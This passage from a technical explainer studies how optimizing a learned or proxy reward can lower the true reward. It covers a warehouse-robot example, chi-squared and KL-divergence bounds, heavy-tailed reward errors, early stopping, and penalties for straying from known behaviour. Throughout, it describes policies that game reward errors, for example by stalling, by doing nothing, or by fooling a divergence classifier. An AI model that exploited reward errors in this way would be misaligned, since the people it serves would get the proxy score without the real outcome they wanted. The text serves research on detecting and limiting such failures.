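Their explanation is geometric. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. Expected return is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so every reward corresponds to a direction, and optimizing a reward means moving as far as possible in that direction within the solid.

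Suppose a warehouse robot divides its time between sorting parcels, scanning them and standing idle. An hour of sorting is truly worth 3, an hour of scanning 1 and an idle hour 0. The learned reward gives 2 for sorting, 3 for scanning and 0 for idling. The robot starts by spending a third of its time on each, then keeps adjusting that split in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest.

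| Stage | Sorting | Scanning | Idle | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| No idle time left | 40% | 60% | 0% | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At first, scanning and sorting both replace idle time, so the learned and true rewards both rise. Once the idle time runs out, the robot can scan more only by sorting less, and the true reward falls. The learned reward's weights were wrong from the start, but the error did no harm while the robot still had idle time.

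In general, if the directions of the learned and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, the first stretch of the optimization path improves both. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn along that face, which may lower the true reward. More optimization makes a decline more likely because the path meets more faces, and each turn carries the same risk. A decline is less likely when the angle between the rewards is smaller.

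### What a correlation guarantees

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how far a policy can safely move when the learned and true rewards correlate on some reference behavior. They measure the movement with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For each combination of state and action, take the share of time the new policy spends on it, subtract the reference share, square the difference, and divide by the reference share. The sum over all combinations is χ². The derivation has four steps:

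1. Express both rewards in standard deviations above or below their averages on the reference behavior. Call the results p for the proxy and z for the true reward. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is r.
2. Take the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for, e = p − rz. Its average on the reference behavior is 0, and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
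3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing how often each combination occurs can raise the average of e by at most √((1 − r²)χ²).
4. The average of e under the new policy is the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. Therefore

   true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Applying step 3 to p instead of e shows that the proxy gain cannot exceed √χ². A gain of 3 standard deviations therefore requires a χ² of at least 9. The table shows the true gain the bound guarantees for a proxy gain of 3.

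| χ² | 9 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.95 | 2.17 | 1.69 | 0.83 | None |
| r = 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.06 | None | None |

Improvement is certain up to a χ² of about 92 when r is 0.95 and about 20.6 when r is 0.75. Swapping the two rewards in step 2 gives a simpler bound, r × proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²). This bound is also valid but more cautious, with limits of about 83 and 11.6 for the same values of r.

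If a policy spends all its time on one-tenth of the reference behavior, in the original proportions, χ² is 9. If it concentrates on about 1 percent, χ² is near 92. The guarantee therefore covers policies that repeat the better parts of known behavior more often. New behavior has a reference share of zero, which makes χ² infinite however rarely the policy produces it, so even a correlation of 0.999 would guarantee nothing for the runner at speed 10 or the spinning arm in Reacher.

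The gain is also relative to the reference behavior's average. If a researcher measures r over D-REX's noisy runs, that average includes robots acting at random, and a policy could exceed it while doing worse than the original demonstrator. The bound uses the correlation between rewards at single steps, so the higher correlations between whole-run returns do not apply to it.

### Rare, very large errors

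A correlation summarizes the learned reward's errors across ordinary behavior, but an optimizer searches for behavior with unusually high scores. The result depends on whether those scores come mainly from real quality or from large errors.

Suppose a score is the sum of true quality, which follows a standard normal distribution, and an independent error with a heavy tail, which exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The chance that quality exceeds 10 is roughly 1 in 10²³, while the chance that the error does is 1 in 1,000. Almost every very high score therefore comes from a large error, so selecting for high scores barely improves quality.

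Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four possible outcomes as selection for a high score becomes stricter:

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The score stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

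When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the outcome is provably benign. If the two are independent, with a variance of 3 for the goal and 1 for the error, each additional point of score raises the goal by 0.75 points on average. The correlation between score and goal among the top scores still approaches zero, so a correlation near zero does not by itself mean that optimization has become harmful.

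They also constructed an example of the strong outcome, in which the error has a heavy tail and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. In that example, a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster, so the harm depends on how the error relates to the goal as well as on how heavy the tail is.

Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard, a penalty on the KL divergence from a trusted policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the learned return has a heavy tail under the trusted policy, some other policy earns an arbitrarily high learned return with almost no divergence. For example, suppose the trusted policy produces a certain output once in a trillion times, and the learned reward overrates that output by 10,000 points. A policy that produces it once in 1,000 times, but otherwise behaves the same, raises its average learned reward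 by about 10, while its true reward hardly changes. Its KL divergence from the trusted policy is only about 0.02, but its χ² divergence is about a million, so a χ² penalty would discourage it much more strongly.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if a learned reward's errors have thin tails and are independent of the true reward, optimizing with a weak enough KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit, provided that the true reward has no upper bound. The two language reward models they examined appeared to have thin tails, but they doubt that errors are independent of the true reward in practice.

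They also point out that a bounded reward prevents this particular failure. In the Atari games, T-REX bounds the reward at each step with a sigmoid. A policy can still collect a small error thousands of times, as the policies that merely prolonged the game did.

### Stopping early

A simple response is to stop optimizing before the true reward falls. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for limiting optimization in this way. Maier and colleagues stress that the difficulty is knowing in advance when to stop.

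Karwowski and colleagues' rule needs less information, namely an upper limit θ on the angle between the learned and true rewards. At each stage, divide the gain in learned return by the distance the policy moves through the solid. Stop when the result drops below

sin θ × ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the size of the learned reward after removing any part that no policy can affect. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within the angle θ would fall.

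The warehouse robot's learned and true rewards are 60 degrees apart, which gives a threshold of 1.87. The learned reward rises by 2.16 per unit of distance while the robot is using up idle time, and by 0.71 afterward. The rule therefore stops the robot when the idle time runs out, which is where the true reward peaks at 1.80. But if the designer wrongly believed the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would be 0.56, and the robot would continue until it only scanned.

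Stopping early also loses reward when the learned reward is correct. If scanning were worth 3 and sorting 2, the same 60-degree limit would stop the robot at 2.60 instead of 3. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every decline but reduced the reward by an average of 10 to 44 percent, depending on the environment. They could supply the correct angle because they had generated both rewards. Estimating the angle for a reward learned from poor demonstrations would require information about good behavior that the demonstrations may not contain.

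Gao and colleagues found that their KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Staying near known behavior

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound suggests subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the learned reward. Language-model training usually penalizes differences from a reference policy's choice of actions instead, but small differences in action can add up over time. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions but let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalized differences in the states the policy reached as well as the actions it took.

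The table shows the median true reward across five training runs. The proxies are hand-written except in the language-model task, which uses a small learned reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In that task, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited states.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
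|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty was harmful in all four tasks, although every proxy correlated with the true reward on the reference behavior. With the χ² penalty, every policy improved on the reference. The penalized policy achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a user could not identify without knowing that reward.

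Tien and colleagues tried a similar remedy with rewards learned from preferences, but it made the results worse. They took their classifier-based estimate of how far policy training moves from the reward's training data (a form of KL divergence) and subtracted a multiple of it from the learned reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried, from 0.01 to 10, appeared to help. The policy apparently exploited errors in the classifier as well as in the reward, by finding behavior that the classifier misclassified as similar to the training data.

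Tien and colleagues kept the classifier fixed while the policy trained, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues kept retraining theirs on the policy's latest behavior, which makes it harder for the policy to keep exploiting the same mistake. This may explain the different results, but the two groups also used different tasks, rewards and penalties. Tien and colleagues' training data included expert runs, so a policy could have stayed close to the data and still performed well. Their result therefore points to a problem with this form of penalty rather than a lack of good behavior in the data.

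With poor demonstrations, even a perfect penalty for leaving known behavior would limit improvement. A learner can still combine the best moments of several clumsy runs. But if the demonstrator only ever crawls, a strong penalty will keep the learner from discovering an upright gait. Weakening the penalty makes that discovery possible but also reduces the protection it provides.

### Caution over several candidate rewards

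A learner can also consider many rewards that fit the demonstrations and choose the policy with the best worst-case return. Karwowski and colleagues derived such a method for all rewards within an angle θ of the learned one. The policy maximizes learned return minus a penalty for any part of its behavior that points away from the learned reward's direction. The penalty is proportional to tan θ, so it is 1.7 times the size of the learned reward at 60 degrees and 11.4 times at 85 degrees.

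This method may find a better compromise than the stopping rule because it searches all policies, not just those along one training path. But its protection still requires the true reward to be in the set of candidates. In Seaquest, nearly all of Bayesian REX's many candidate rewards overrated the do-nothing policy, and a cautious choice among them would have favored that policy too. Averaging several rewards, which Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest as a possible remedy, has the same weakness.

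A set of candidate rewards that is too wide has the opposite problem, because almost any new behavior scores badly under at least one candidate. In Breakout, Bayesian REX's cautious estimate penalized the policy that scored 401. In Syed and Schapire's game, uncertainty about whether each feature was good or bad meant the learner could do no better than imitate the demonstrator.

### Asking the demonstrator again

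New information can reduce the need for caution. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping condition to decide when to gather more information about the reward. The warehouse robot would stop when it ran out of idle time, and the designer could then ask whether an hour of sorting is worth more than an hour of scanning. If it is, the robot can shift all its time to sorting and earn a true reward of 3, instead of the 1.80 it would earn by simply stopping.

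Questions take up the demonstrator's time, and the answers may not correct the mistake. Tien and colleagues' policies still performed poorly after 50 rounds of new comparisons with correct labels. Their procedure compared whatever the current policy did, whereas the warehouse question concerns the trade-off that the learned reward got wrong. In a task with dozens of features, finding that question may be the harder part. The learner must also show the demonstrator the unfamiliar behavior before adopting it, which is easy in a simulator but could be dangerous with a real robot holding a spoon near someone's face.
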